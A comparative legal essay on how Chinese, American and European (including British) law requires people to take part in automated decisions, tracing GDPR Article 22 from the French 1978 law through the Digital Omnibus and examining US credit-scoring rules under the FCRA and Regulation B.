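# Human Participation in Automated Decisions: Chinese, American and European Rules Compared

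## How people take part in automated decisions, and three views of why they should

An automated decision is a decision about a person that a computer system produces, with or without a human taking part. Banks use such systems to grant or refuse credit, welfare agencies to check claims, some courts to estimate whether a defendant will offend again, and companies to assign work and sometimes to dismiss workers. China, the United States and the European Union (EU) all have rules that call for a person to take part in some of these decisions. The rules differ over which decisions need a person, what that person must do, and what remedy follows if nobody does it. Several scholars trace these differences to older ideas about what a society owes the people it judges. Their explanations are plausible, though some seem too neat, and they are easier to assess once it is clear what "taking part" can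 mean.

### Where a person can stand

Suppose a woman applies to a bank for a loan. The bank's software turns her income, debts and payment record into a score meant to predict whether she will repay. Her score falls below the cut-off, so the bank refuses the loan. People could have taken part in that decision in several ways, some of which are still open to her.

A loan officer might have made the decision, weighing the score against something missing from the data, such as a new job that starts next month. Or the software might have proposed a refusal that an employee then had to approve. Both arrangements put a human in the loop, meaning that the decision cannot take effect until a person has acted on it. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026), which tries to clarify the field's vocabulary, compares that person to a gate. It counts a compulsory sign-off as a gate even when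 the approval has become pure routine.

An applicant who is refused automatically may be able to ask a person to re-examine the decision. This is called human review. It usually begins only if she knows she can ask for it and does so. Otherwise, a person may never consider her case.

The bank may also have human oversight, meaning staff who decide no individual case but supervise the running system and can understand, correct or stop it. Baum and Laux treat such a supervisor as a switch, because refusals go out by default unless the supervisor interrupts them. A supervisor who watches the queue before the letters go out can stop the applicant's refusal, but one who reads the logs every Friday can only change the settings for later applicants. A supervisor can also set limits before the system runs, for instance that it may never refuse a loan below a certain sum.

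Baum and Laux place the step from gate to switch between two adjacent levels of an older scale of automation. At level 5 the computer acts if the human approves, and at level 6 it acts unless the human vetoes in time. A bank could move from one to the other by changing one setting. Baum and Laux add that holding the switch does not by itself count as human oversight under the AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, because the supervisor must also be prepared and able to intervene effectively.

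Finally, the bank might let applicants opt out of the software, so that a person handles the application from the start. *The right to human decision*, a paper from the machine-learning conference ICML, distinguishes this right from a right to contest a decision before a human reviewer and a right to keep machines out of certain kinds of decision. The last is by far the strongest, because the bank must use a human decision-maker even if the applicant would accept an automated decision.

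European and Chinese law usually reserve their individual rights for solely automated decisions. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, is limited in this way, and so is the Chinese right to refuse a decision made by automated means alone. If any human involvement were enough to escape the category, a bank could avoid these rules by paying a clerk to press "confirm" on every refusal. Wagner's *Liable, but Not in Control?* calls the inclusion of people as rubber stamps "quasi-automation". It is therefore more useful to define a decision as solely automated when no human has real influence on the outcome. On that definition, the bank's refusals are still solely automated, because the clerk approves them without examining them. The clerk is still a gate in Baum and Laux's sense, because nothing happens until the clerk presses the button.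 Whether a decision needs a person's action to take effect is thus a separate question from whether it is solely automated in law, and companies have most reason to blur the two in cases like this one.

Influence is hard to measure, though. A conscientious loan officer may form her whole impression of an applicant from the score. Baum and Laux distinguish people who reach their own judgement and then combine it with the machine's from people whose judgement could not have had the same content without the machine. Two employees with identical job descriptions may belong to different groups. *The right to human decision* adds that hybrid deciders, part human and part AI, will make the distinction even harder to draw.

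People also tend to follow a machine's output even when it is wrong, which is known as automation bias. Jones (2015), in *The Ironies of Automation Law*, recalls that in 1988 the crew of the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an airliner with 290 civilians aboard. The ship's radar system, designed to detect Soviet bombers, had at first identified the plane as an enemy, and nobody on the crew was willing to challenge it. In five case studies of how lawmakers respond to such problems, Jones finds that they simply put a human into the loop or took one out, and ended up further from the value they meant to protect. A statute that calls for human involvement may therefore not achieve its purpose.

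### Dignity in Europe, objectivity in America

Jones (2017), in *The right to a human in the loop*, looked to history to explain why the law should care whether a person took part in a decision like the bank's refusal, even if it was correct. She compared how the United States made its laws on privacy and data protection with how the countries of the EU and the Council of Europe made theirs, and traced the role of automation in each. She found two "legal constructions" of the same technology, meaning two views of what a computer does to a person that lawmakers had written into law.

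In the European view, automatic processing threatens the dignity of the person whom the data describe, and the remedy is a right to a human in the loop. In the American view, lawmakers promote full automation as a way to establish, and even celebrate, the fairness and objectivity of computers. A human loan officer is therefore a safeguard in the European view but a possible source of prejudice in the American one. Jones regards both views as culturally entrenched. She describes the European right as subtle, notes that the United States lacks it, and expected the difference to keep mattering as automation spread.

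In *Digital Dignity*, Kadioglu Kumtepe and Riley (2024) defend the European view more strongly than Jones, who is reporting it. They call dignity the demand for humanity in our systems, and they borrow a distinction between a person's condition, roughly her well-being, and her status as an equal. A good automated system may improve people's condition, but a state can diminish their status when it uses their data without their explicit consent to judge whether they qualify for basic entitlements. Among the rights that flow from dignity, Kadioglu Kumtepe and Riley therefore list an immunity from automated decision-making without human judgement. This implies that software can wrong an applicant even when its decision about her is correct, so making it more accurate would not remove the wrong.

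They also concede that dignity is a "shibboleth", an idea with great moral force and no clear content, and that its direct effect in court may be limited. In *The Right to a Human Decision*, Adam-Prassl (2026) examines the motives for the European right, from accurate decisions to individual dignity, and concludes that it has failed on all of them. He would replace a general right to a human in the loop with ways of involving people before, after and above the loop. He still wants the law to protect human agency, but disagrees about how.

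The American view judges automated decisions by comparing them with human ones. Lobel (2024), in *Automation Rights*, argues that law and policy lack a robust comparison of AI with human deciders, and wants laws that correct both excessive trust in algorithms and excessive aversion to them. She also thinks that an outsized fear of losing privacy has hindered rules that would require fuller data. Huq (2020), in *A Right to a Human Decision*, doubts the European right to a human decision and would replace it with a right to "a well-calibrated machine decision". Both arguments require only that a tested system do better than the official it replaces, not that computers be neutral. This makes the American view more exposed to evidence than the European one, because it fails wherever a system reproduces the prejudices of the officials whose past decisions supplied its data.

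On this view, the person's protection lies mostly outside the decision. A lender that denies credit must send an adverse action notice stating its reasons. Due process, the constitutional guarantee of fair procedure, applies when government takes something away. A refused customer can also try another lender.

The best-known explanation of why two groups of rich democracies view the same machine so differently comes from *The Two Western Cultures of Privacy* (Whitman, 2004), which predates most of this debate. It argues that privacy law on the European continent protects dignity, above all a person's control over her name, image and reputation, mainly against the press. American privacy law protects liberty against officials who intrude on the home. Each side therefore accepts practices that shock the other. In 1996 the European Court of Human Rights upheld a French refusal to let parents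 name their daughter Fleur de Marie, which Americans would regard as an outrageous use of state power. Americans, for their part, accept credit reporting without much complaint.

In 2004 Whitman drew a sharp contrast between credit reporting in continental Europe and the United States. In France the central bank kept a file of people who had defaulted, and lenders could not pool records on anyone else. In Germany consumers signed a clause that let lenders share data about them, and the reports concentrated on insolvency and default. In the United States a merchant could see a customer's whole credit history, even if the customer had never missed a payment. Whitman acknowledges that the continental approach makes consumer credit harder to get.

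Whitman also rejects the usual view that European protection of dignity began as a reaction to Nazism. French and German courts protected the personal honour of high-ranking people as early as the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries, and the law then extended that protection until it covered everyone. He calls this "leveling up" and argues that some of it took place under fascism.

Whitman's account applies less well to automated decisions than people who cite it tend to assume. A right to control one's public image explains why French law kept a solvent customer's records away from shopkeepers, but not why a person rather than a program should have to read them. *Gender Transition*, a 2021 article on whether people who change gender have a right to be forgotten, objects that Whitman reduces dignity to honour and image, and argues that it is an abstract capacity for self-determination. The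 European view of automation needs this fuller meaning, because only then is there something wrong with a process that never treats the applicant as someone who might explain herself. Whitman gives good support to Jones's general claim that the two legal traditions start from different places, but only weak support to the particular right to human involvement.

### The person in the Chinese order

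The Chinese government describes its approach to AI as "people-centred", but the phrase does not mean what a European reader might assume. In 2019 the Ministry of Science and Technology issued eight principles for responsible AI, drafted by an expert group. According to *Lofty principles, conflicting incentives*, by the German China research institute MERICS, their mention of "human rights" does not imply liberal democratic values. "Societal security" means stability, and puts collective wellbeing, as the Chinese Communist Party defines it, ahead of individual freedoms. The World Economic Forum's *Can China and Europe find common ground on AI ethics?* (2021) notes that the European texts say AI "must be fair", while the Chinese principles ask developers to eliminate prejudice and discrimination as far as possible. The Chinese wording sets a goal rather than a condition, and leaves the pace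 to whoever is in charge.

Chinese data law contains a corresponding idea of the person, which Wang (2024) traces through three terms in *Contextualizing Personal Information*. The oldest, *yinsi*, came from Confucian morality, in which an upright person had nothing to hide and the community had a claim on private conduct. In the early People's Republic it came to mean indecent matters between men and women, and a 1956 decision exempted such cases from public trial, along with cases involving state secrets or juvenile offenders. A broader word for privacy entered the statutes in 1982. Wang sees "personal information", the term in today's law, as largely an economic construct through which the state both protects data and puts it to use in the market. The Chinese constitution contains no written right to privacy, and since August 2016 courts may not base a judgment directly on the constitution,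 so a refused applicant in China has to rely on a right set out in a statute.

In *Authoritarian Privacy*, Jia (2024) asks why a government that watches its citizens so closely would pass privacy laws at all. His main answer is that they give legitimacy to the party-state (the government and the Party that directs it), which presents itself as protecting citizens from criminals, greedy firms and careless local officials, but never from the central leadership. When regulators punished the ride-hailing company Didi, their representative listed its violations one by one, including violations involving 107 million items of passengers' facial-recognition data. A national legislative office also declared unlawful some local regulations that let traffic police search drivers' phones. In both cases, higher authorities provided the protection. Jia also describes enforcement as coming in campaigns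 that closely follow signals from higher levels.

From this we can infer a Chinese reason for human participation, although Jia and Wang write about privacy and data rather than automated decisions. The person belongs to a social order whose fairness and stability the party-state guarantees, and an official or employee must take part in a decision so that somebody is answerable to a supervisor for it. The right to refuse counts against this theory, because it belongs to the individual and its wording is close to that of the European right. We would not expect such a right if responsibility only ran upward.

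### The trouble with national cultures

Whitman warns against reducing each system to a single value. He calls his contrast "relative and not absolute", and points to American judges who admire European dignity and to European protections against the state. The customs he describes also change. For example, France had already loosened its law on first names in 1993.

Attitudes to privacy have changed faster in China. *Saving Face* (Li, Bronfman and Zhou, 2016) treats Chinese privacy as a value that takes its meaning from social, historical and cultural context, which is surely right as far as it goes. But Jia finds evidence of privacy norms in Confucian and Daoist texts, Ming dynasty medical records and an eighteenth-century novel, so a culture without privacy can't explain why privacy law arrived late. He finds no legal right to privacy in that tradition. Under Mao, work units supervised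 their members' marriages and births, and neighbourhood committees kept charts of women's menstrual cycles. By the 1990s, market reform, larger homes and Western ideas had led people to regard much more of their lives as private. Expectations that change this much within a lifetime are unlikely to be a fixed cause of China's privacy rules. When a team under the scholar Zhou Hanhua began drafting a personal information law in 2003, it also drew on foreign models as well as local needs.

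Survey figures that Jia cites are consistent with this. Support for government surveillance was 52 per cent in China, 47 per cent in the United Kingdom, 40 per cent in Germany and 38 per cent in the United States. Trust in the central government's use of facial recognition differed more, at 60 per cent in China against 35 per cent in the United States, although people may answer such questions guardedly in a country that punishes dissent. In an interview with the newsletter Pekingnology, the Chinese policy scholar Xue Lan suggests that attitudes differ because Europeans and Americans remember how painful it was for their societies to adjust to the earlier industrial revolutions.

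American law does not fit the view assigned to it either. Jones's 2015 article puts American rules on automated telephone calls under the same heading, "in the loop", as the European right to a fair decision. Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, show that law already regularly affects whether people stay in automated decision systems or leave them. Huq, a critic of the right to a human decision, sees American law moving towards it, especially in criminal justice. *The right to human decision* counts the United States, China and the EU among the governments that have endorsed such a right. These endorsements come from ethics guidelines, which are easy for governments to issue, so they do not refute Jones's finding that the United States lacked the right in 2017. But they suggest that the idea is probably not foreign to any of the three societies.

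### The kinds of rule

Some differences that look cultural may come from how each system makes rules. The EU legislates mainly through regulations, which apply directly in every member state, and directives, which each state must write into its own law. The GDPR is a regulation that replaced a 1995 directive. In the United States, Congress often passes statutes for a single sector, such as credit. Agencies write detailed rules under these statutes, and states add their own laws, so an applicant's rights can depend on what she applied for and where she lives.

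China's rules include laws passed by the National People's Congress or its Standing Committee, measures issued by ministries and regulators, and policy documents in which the Supreme People's Court instructs lower courts. *Artificial Intelligence "Law(s)" in China* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) also counts technical standards and pilot projects, some of which begin as local experiments and end as national standards. China still has no general AI law. A 2025 amendment to the Cybersecurity Law requires the state to support AI innovation and strengthen ethical governance, but it creates no detailed duties for companies, according to Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance*. The legislature put an AI law on its 2025 and 2026 work plans without publishing an official draft. A Chinese bank that wants to know whether a person must look at a loan refusal therefore has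 to consult the general data statutes and anything its own regulator has issued.

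## From the French law of 1978 to Article 22 of the GDPR

The European rule on solely automated decisions began in France, after a scandal over linking government files rather than over automated decisions. On 21 March 1974 the newspaper *Le Monde* ran an article by Philippe Boucher under the headline "Safari, or the hunt for the French". SAFARI was the acronym of a project at INSEE, the national statistics institute, to computerise its population register and use each person's identification number, which dated from the Vichy regime, to link the files that different ministries held on them. Boucher discussed the project alongside the Interior Ministry's plans to computerise police records, and the public outcry was immediate.

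Within days Prime Minister Pierre Messmer forbade ministries to connect their files without his approval. The government then appointed a commission on computing and liberties, usually called the Tricot commission after its general rapporteur, Bernard Tricot. Its 1975 report warned that computers could not only expose secrets but also tighten institutions' control over individuals and make unequal relations worse. The law of 6 January 1978 on computing, files and liberties then created a regulator, the CNIL.

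SAFARI would have linked files without deciding anything about anyone, so the scandal alone does not explain why the law dealt with decisions. The connection is that combining a person's tax, health and police records creates a profile, which an official can use to judge her without ever meeting her.

### What the French law prohibited

Article 2 of the 1978 law prohibited courts from using automated processing that defined a person's profile or personality as a basis for any decision that involved assessing human behaviour. Administrative bodies and private parties could use such processing, but not as the *sole* basis for a decision of this kind. A French bank could therefore refuse a customer partly because of a score, but a judge could not rest a judgment on a personality profile even when there were other grounds.

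A likely reason for the stricter rule is that a court can take away a person's liberty and has to answer for its own reasoning. The rule survives, slightly reworded, in Article 47 of the same statute. It would prevent a French court from basing a sentence even partly on the kind of risk score that some American courts consult.

Neither prohibition had an exception, even for people who agreed to the processing, and both applied without anyone having to invoke them. But they were narrow. A program that refused loans to everyone under 21 probably fell outside Article 2, because it did not assess behaviour or define a personality. Article 3 was broader and gave people a right to know and dispute the information and reasoning behind any automated result that an institution used against them.

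This history conflicts with Whitman's view that fear of the state is mainly an American concern, because the French were afraid of their own government's computers. The 1978 law does open with the language of dignity, as Article 1 requires that computing not harm human identity, human rights, private life or liberties. But the French had both concerns at the same time, and the dignity argument alone would not have produced a statute in 1978.

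### From a ban to a right

When the European Commission drafted a data protection directive in 1990, it copied the French wording on "administrative or private" decisions almost exactly but left out the stricter rule for courts. In 1992 the Commission explained its concern that human decision-makers might give too much weight to the output of sophisticated software because it looks objective, and so abdicate responsibility. This is automation bias, though the term was not yet common in law. Yet the draft covered only decisions based solely on automated processing, so it did not apply to the case the Commission had described, in which a person makes the decision but defers to the machine. Every later version has the same gap, which regulators have tried to narrow by interpreting the word "solely".

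The final text, Article 15 of the 1995 Data Protection Directive, required member states to grant people a right not to be subject to such decisions, whereas the French law had prohibited them. Unlike the French law, it also allowed exceptions. A company could make an automated decision in connection with a contract if it gave the customer what she had asked for or protected her interests in some other way, for instance by letting her put her point of view. A national law could also authorise automated decisions if it contained safeguards. The rule applied only to processing meant to evaluate personal aspects such as creditworthiness, reliability or performance at work.

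Each state had to write the directive into its own law, so the change of wording had practical effects. Germany prohibited such decisions, with exceptions. Britain's Data Protection Act 1998 let a person send an organisation a written notice forbidding it to make decisions about her by automated means alone. If she had sent no notice, the organisation had to tell her that it had made such a decision, and she had 21 days to ask it to reconsider. An applicant refused by a German bank could therefore argue that the automated decision was itself unlawful, while one refused in Britain usually had to act before she could rely on the law.

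### How Article 22 works

The GDPR, which has applied since May 2018, replaced these national versions with one text. Under Article 22 a person has "the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing" if the decision produces legal effects concerning her or similarly significantly affects her. The processing no longer has to evaluate her personality or conduct, and profiling, the automated evaluation of a person, is now only one example of what the rule covers.

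Whether the rule protects the refused loan applicant depends on whether there was a "decision" and who made it. The GDPR does not define the word, but Recital 71, one of the explanatory passages that precede the binding articles, indicates that a decision may include a "measure", so the term covers more than formal letters of refusal. It can also cover what another company does before the lender acts. In its 2023 SCHUFA ruling, the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, held that producing a credit score can itself be a decision if a lender draws strongly on it.

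The word "solely" has caused more trouble. The main regulatory answer to rubber-stamping is a set of guidelines that the Article 29 Working Party, the group of European data protection regulators that preceded the European Data Protection Board, revised in February 2018. The Board endorsed them that May. Under the guidelines, a company cannot escape Article 22 by fabricating human involvement. Routinely applying automatically generated profiles without any actual influence on the result does not count as human involvement. The person must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. When the company assesses the risks of its processing, it should also record how far people take part and at what stage.

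This test works well for a clerk who presses "confirm" on every refusal, but less well for a qualified loan officer who has full authority, opens every file and has not departed from the score in three years. Her authority and competence are easy to document, but the record doesn't show whether she influences the decisions. A regulator would have to look at how long she spends on each file, what she can see besides the score and how often she disagrees with it. Even then, a low rate of disagreement might only mean that the score is good. Dutch judges examined this kind of practice when drivers sued the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola.

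Article 22 applies either in full or not at all. If the officer's involvement is meaningful, the refused applicant loses the article's rights to human intervention and to contest the decision, although she keeps her other data protection rights. She may have no more chance to explain herself than she would have had with the software.

Legal effects are fairly easy to recognise. The guidelines give the refusal of a housing benefit, the cancellation of a contract and the denial of entry to a country as examples. "Similarly significant" effects include those that seriously alter a person's circumstances, behaviour or choices, last a long time, or lead to exclusion or discrimination. Recital 71 names the automatic refusal of an online credit application and recruitment without human intervention. Most targeted advertising does not have a similarly significant effect, though the guidelines accept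 that it might, for example when an advertiser uses knowledge of a person's vulnerabilities.

Three exceptions then permit solely automated decisions:

- the decision is necessary for entering into or performing a contract between the person and the organisation;
- EU or national law authorises the decision and lays down suitable safeguards;
- the person has given explicit consent.

The contract exception has caused the most argument because its scope depends on the meaning of "necessary". According to the guidelines, automation is not necessary if the company has effective, less intrusive ways to reach the same goal, but an employer with tens of thousands of applications for one job may need software to reduce the pile. A bank with 40 loan applications a week would find it harder to argue that it needs such software. Consent is also difficult to rely on because it must be free, and an applicant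 who has to choose between the software and no loan hardly has a free choice.

National laws have used the remaining exception in different ways. German law allows insurers to settle some claims automatically, particularly when the customer gets what she asked for. France, where the rule began, has let public bodies make individual decisions by algorithm alone since 2018, provided that they use no sensitive data and can explain in detail how the program handled the person's case. The Constitutional Council, which reviews French statutes, upheld the 2018 law but ruled out algorithms that can revise their own rules without the public body's control. An official must still take part in deciding an administrative appeal.

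Where a company relies on contract or consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express her point of view and contest the decision. If it relies on a national law, the safeguards come from that law. Under the guidelines, the reviewer should have authority to change the outcome and should examine everything relevant, including anything she adds. The company normally has a month to tell her what it has done about her request. Recital 71 also mentions an explanation of the decision, but Article 22 does not. Separate provisions entitle her to meaningful information about the logic involved. Tighter conditions apply to sensitive data, such as health or ethnic origin. A company that breaches these rules risks a fine of up to €20 million or 4 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

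### Does the applicant have to object?

Article 22 grants a "right", but lawyers have disagreed about whether people must invoke it to be protected. If it is a prohibition, a bank needs one of the exceptions before it lets software alone refuse an applicant. If it is a right to object, the bank may use the software and has to provide a human decision-maker only for applicants who object, which most people never do.

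The wording favours reading Article 22 as a right to object rather than a prohibition. Article 22 also appears among provisions that people exercise by making a request, such as the right to see their data. The directive on police data that the EU adopted alongside the GDPR requires member states to prohibit solely automated decisions unless a law authorises them. This suggests that the EU would have used similar wording in Article 22 if it had wanted a prohibition.

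I think the structure of Article 22 more convincingly supports the opposite reading, that the article is a prohibition. It makes an exception for explicit consent, but if a company could decide automatically until somebody objected, it would have no reason to collect that consent first. Under Recital 71, automated decisions "should be allowed" in listed cases, which implies that they are not allowed in others. The Working Party read the article as a general prohibition for reasons like these, and the Court of Justice took the same view in SCHUFA, holding that nobody needs to invoke the prohibition individually.

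### The Digital Omnibus

On 19 November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a bill that amends several EU digital laws at once. The Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026) reprints the Commission's wording. Under it, a decision with legal or similarly significant effects "may be based solely on automated processing" only in the three existing cases. The contract exception would apply "regardless of whether the decision could be taken otherwise than by solely automated means". A bank could therefore rely on it even if a loan officer could have handled the application.

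The words "only where" in the Commission's redraft of Article 22 would still forbid every decision outside the three cases, and would do so more plainly than today's "right". AK Europa's *Digital Omnibus Package* (2026), a paper from the Brussels office of Austria's chambers of labour, is therefore only partly right to describe the redraft as a move away from a general ban. The loosening is in the contract exception, which covers much of what banks, insurers and online platforms do with their customers. The right to human intervention would remain, although the paragraph that contains it refers to a paragraph 2 that the redraft would abolish.

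In recital 38 of the proposal, the Commission gives legal certainty as its reason. There is a reasonable case for the proposal, because people could take almost any decision that software takes, given enough time and staff. A strict reading of "necessary" therefore leaves the contract exception nearly empty, and lawmakers presumably meant it to cover something. Under the recital, a company that can choose between equally effective automated systems should use the less intrusive one, but this comparison does not include human decision-makers.

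Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), in *The Digital Omnibus and EU data governance*, argues that a company could then justify automation by the way it had designed its service. A lender could call automated refusals necessary because it employs no loan officers. Domínguez de Olazábal works for European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of campaign groups that opposes the whole package. The point still holds, because necessity is a real test only if someone outside the company can say that it should have organised itself differently.

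The campaign group Liberties fears that automated decisions will spread, and cites the Dutch welfare scandal. This is a weaker objection to this particular change, because welfare agencies rarely make decisions under a contract with the claimant. They rely on the exception for decisions authorised by law, which the Commission left as it was.

The change soon met opposition from member state governments in the Council of the EU. According to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft*, the compromise text of 20 February 2026 deleted the amendment to Article 22 and recital 38, which would leave the current article in place. In *The Digital Omnibus* (2026), published in March, EDRi welcomed the deletion but still called for the entire bill to be rejected.

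Ambassadors of the member states agreed the Council's negotiating mandate on 21 October 2026, two weeks after a failed attempt. *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks* (Rijo, 2026) describes a text of 179 pages. It is unclear whether the February draft's deletion concerning Article 22 survived in this text. A summary of the main GDPR changes by SCL, the British Society for Computers and Law, does not mention the article, but this does not prove that the deletion survived, because other positions changed between February and October. For example, EDRi reported in March that the Council was dropping the Commission's definition of scientific research, but SCL's summary of the mandate includes a new, "principles-based" definition.

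Public argument about the mandate has focused on a different clause, on the use of personal data for AI. In *AI* (2026), noyb, the privacy group led by the Austrian lawyer Max Schrems, objects that companies could presume a legitimate interest in processing personal data whenever they develop or use AI. This would not by itself permit automated refusals, because a bank that lets software alone decide needs an Article 22 exception as well as a legal basis for handling the applicant's data. The clause would make the legal basis easier to obtain but leave the exceptions unchanged.

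Even Germany's vote on the mandate is disputed. Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, reports that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against it, whereas noyb counts Germany among its supporters.

Negotiations cannot begin until the European Parliament adopts a position, which Rudl expects in February 2027. Members have tabled more than 1,000 amendments, according to Rijo. The Paypers' *EU Council backs GDPR change on AI data use* (2026) reports, citing noyb, that most of the centre-right European People's Party favours looser rules, the centre-left defends the present ones and far-right groups increasingly oppose the proposals. Until Parliament and the Council agree on a text, Article 22 applies in its original wording.

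### The British alternative

The United Kingdom kept the GDPR, including Article 22, in its own law when it left the EU, and has since gone further than the Commission proposed. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the article with four new ones, 22A to 22D, which took effect in February 2026 and permit most solely automated decisions. A British bank can now let software refuse a loan without showing that the software is necessary for the contract or obtaining explicit consent. It still needs an ordinary legal basis for using the applicant's data, and its own legitimate interests will often suffice.

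In return, it must give her information about the decision, let her make representations, and enable her to obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. These duties resemble the safeguards in Article 22 of the GDPR. The older, restrictive approach still applies to sensitive data. A company that uses health records to make automated decisions generally needs explicit consent, or a contract or law combined with a substantial public interest.

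The Act is clearer than the GDPR about what counts as human participation. A decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it, and anyone applying that test must consider how far profiling produced the result. These provisions put the substance of the regulators' guidelines into statute. But ministers may make regulations on which kinds of involvement count as meaningful, so a later government could reduce the range of decisions that count as solely automated without a new Act.

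For the woman refused a loan, the practical difference is who has to act. In the EU, the bank must find an exception before it automates the decision, and she can complain to a regulator if it had none. In Britain, the bank may go ahead, and her protection depends largely on whether it informs her properly and whether she then asks for a person to intervene. The British position under the 1998 Act was similar. The European Commission evidently does not think this difference rules out equivalence, since in December 2025 it renewed its decision that British law protects personal data to a standard essentially equivalent to the EU's.

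## Credit scores in the United States and Germany

American lending rules grew out of complaints about human loan officers rather than computers. Until the 1970s, a loan officer usually interviewed the applicant and could count almost anything against them. Many lenders discounted a married woman's income because they assumed she would soon have children, and some asked for a doctor's letter about birth control. A divorced woman might have no credit record because the accounts had been in her husband's name. Banks refused Black applicants without having to explain why, and avoided lending in some neighbourhoods altogether.

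Credit bureaus, the companies that collect records on borrowers and sell them to lenders, often made this worse. Their investigators asked neighbours about a person's drinking, marriage and housekeeping, and put the answers in files the person had no right to see. Pasquale's *Data Access and AI Explainability* (2025), a short book on people's rights to the data behind decisions about them, describes how points largely replaced these accounts. By the 1960s the firm Fair Isaac was assigning point values to parts of a borrower's credit history. In a very simple version, an applicant starts with 800 points and loses 25 for each late payment or credit inquiry (a lender's request to see her file), and a loan officer's opinion of her marriage cannot change the total.

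The score still depends on what earlier lenders did, because someone whom banks have always turned away has no repayments to show. According to Pasquale, scoring of this kind shut out tens of millions of people, many of whom could easily have repaid a loan.

### What Congress required

The Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970 governs credit bureaus and anyone who uses their reports. A bureau must follow reasonable procedures to keep its files accurate. People may see their files and dispute what is in them. The bureau then normally has 30 days to investigate, and it must correct or delete anything it cannot verify. A lender that refuses an applicant because of a report must name the bureau and say that it did not make the decision and cannot explain it. The lender must also tell the applicant that she can get a free copy of her file if she asks within 60 days. Since 2011 the lender has also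 had to disclose any credit score it used and the main factors that lowered it.

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 addressed lending decisions made by loan officers. At first it prohibited discrimination by sex and marital status. In 1976 Congress added race, colour, religion, national origin, age and income from public assistance, and gave refused applicants a right to a statement of reasons. Having to give written reasons makes it harder for a lender to act on prejudice, and the applicant learns what she might change. If the lender breaks the law, she can sue for her losses and for up to $10,000 in punitive damages.

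The detailed rules are in Regulation B, which the Federal Reserve wrote and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) took over in 2011. The regulation divides lenders' methods of evaluating applicants into two kinds. A scoring system is "empirically derived, demonstrably and statistically sound" if its designers compared creditworthy with uncreditworthy applicants from a reasonably recent period and used accepted statistical methods to build and validate it, and if the lender has it rechecked periodically. Every other method is "judgmental", including a points table that a branch manager drew up without statistical analysis.

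The label matters most for age. A statistically sound system may award points for age as long as it does not mark down applicants who are 62 or older. A loan officer may not count age directly, and may use it only to assess something else that bears on repayment, such as whether the applicant's income will fall at retirement. The drafters evidently trusted a tested formula to use age directly, but not a loan officer. This strongly supports Jones's finding that American lawmakers saw automation as a source of fairness, and the evidence comes from binding rules rather than speeches.

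### From points to reasons

When a bank refuses a loan, it normally has 30 days from receiving the complete application to send an adverse action notice. The notice must give the principal reasons or tell the applicant that she can ask for them. According to a submission to Congress by the National Consumer Law Center (2026), an advocacy group for low-income consumers, the reasons must be specific and describe the factors the lender actually considered or scored. The bank cannot simply write that she failed to reach a qualifying score.

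A credit score is a single number, so a bank that refuses a loan has to work backwards from the score to the reasons. Suppose the bank's system uses five factors and refuses anyone with fewer than 235 points, and a woman who applies for a loan has 190.

| Factor | Her points | Average for applicants at or just above the cut-off | Her shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record of payments | 55 | 80 | 25 |
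| Share of credit limit in use | 30 | 50 | 20 |
| Time in current job | 10 | 25 | 15 |
| Length of credit history | 45 | 40 | none |
| Income | 50 | 45 | none |
| Total | 190 | 240 | |

The official commentary on Regulation B allows a bank to choose its reasons by this comparison. The bank ranks the shortfalls and lists the largest, so her notice would give her payment record, the share of her credit limit in use and her time in her current job. According to the commentary, listing more than four reasons is unlikely to help an applicant.

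The bank may also compare her with all applicants instead of those who barely passed. If all applicants average 65 points for payments and 55 for credit in use, her shortfalls on those factors become 10 and 25, and credit in use moves to the top of the list. Both notices would be lawful. The reasons are accurate in that she lost points on each factor, but their order depends partly on the comparison group the bank chose before she applied.

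The notice can also be very brief. Under the commentary, a lender may write "length of residence" without adding that the period was too short. The applicant would not learn how many points she lost for each factor, or whether improving two of them would have been enough.

If her file wrongly shows a late payment, however, she can dispute it with the bureau and apply again once the bureau has corrected it. Regulation B also requires a lender that looks at credit history to consider, if she asks, information suggesting that the history misrepresents her creditworthiness. This is the nearest American equivalent to the European right to express a point of view, but it does not require a person to consider the information. The rule probably would not cover a new job that starts next month, because the job has nothing to do with her past credit.

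Neither statute therefore entitles the applicant to a human decision-maker. Many card issuers let refused applicants telephone an employee who can reverse the decision, but they do so voluntarily. Both statutes apply equally whether a person or a program made the decision. If a loan officer refuses her, the reasons she is given must be the ones the officer actually considered.

### Models that do not add up

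In the worked example, each factor contributes its own points, so the bank can see how many points the applicant lost for each. Many newer models combine factors in ways that make this harder. Suppose a model deducts 40 points only when an applicant both has a new job and uses most of her credit limit. A common method of explaining such models splits the loss equally, so the bank would report two reasons worth 20 points each, although changing either one would restore all 40.

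Lenders may also use data with a less obvious link to credit than payment records. Pasquale imagines a lender that trains a model on 500 data points about each of 100,000 people, including the websites they visit, the food they buy, their music playlists, and public records of voting and arrests. Under Regulation B's commentary, a lender must disclose the real reason for its decision, such as the age of the applicant's car, even if she cannot see how that reason relates to repayment. A notice that lists "music playlists" could therefore comply, though she would have little idea how to improve her chances.

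In 2022 the CFPB took the position in *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* that lenders using complex algorithms must give the same specific reasons for refusing credit as other lenders, and that a lender could not excuse itself because its technology was "too complicated or opaque to understand". In practice, a lender that could not explain a model could not lawfully use it to refuse people. In 2023 the CFPB added that lenders could not just tick a reason on its sample form if the real reason was something else.

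On 12 May 2025, under the second Trump administration, the CFPB withdrew dozens of guidance documents. Its *Withdrawn Guidance* lists both circulars, and also the circular that had set up the system of circulars. The National Consumer Law Center argues that the agency withdrew them in bulk without rejecting their reasoning, and that the duty remains because it comes from the statute and Regulation B. This is legally correct. The main loss is that refused applicants can no longer point to the regulator's view that a complicated model is no excuse, and lenders have less reason to expect the regulator to act on it.

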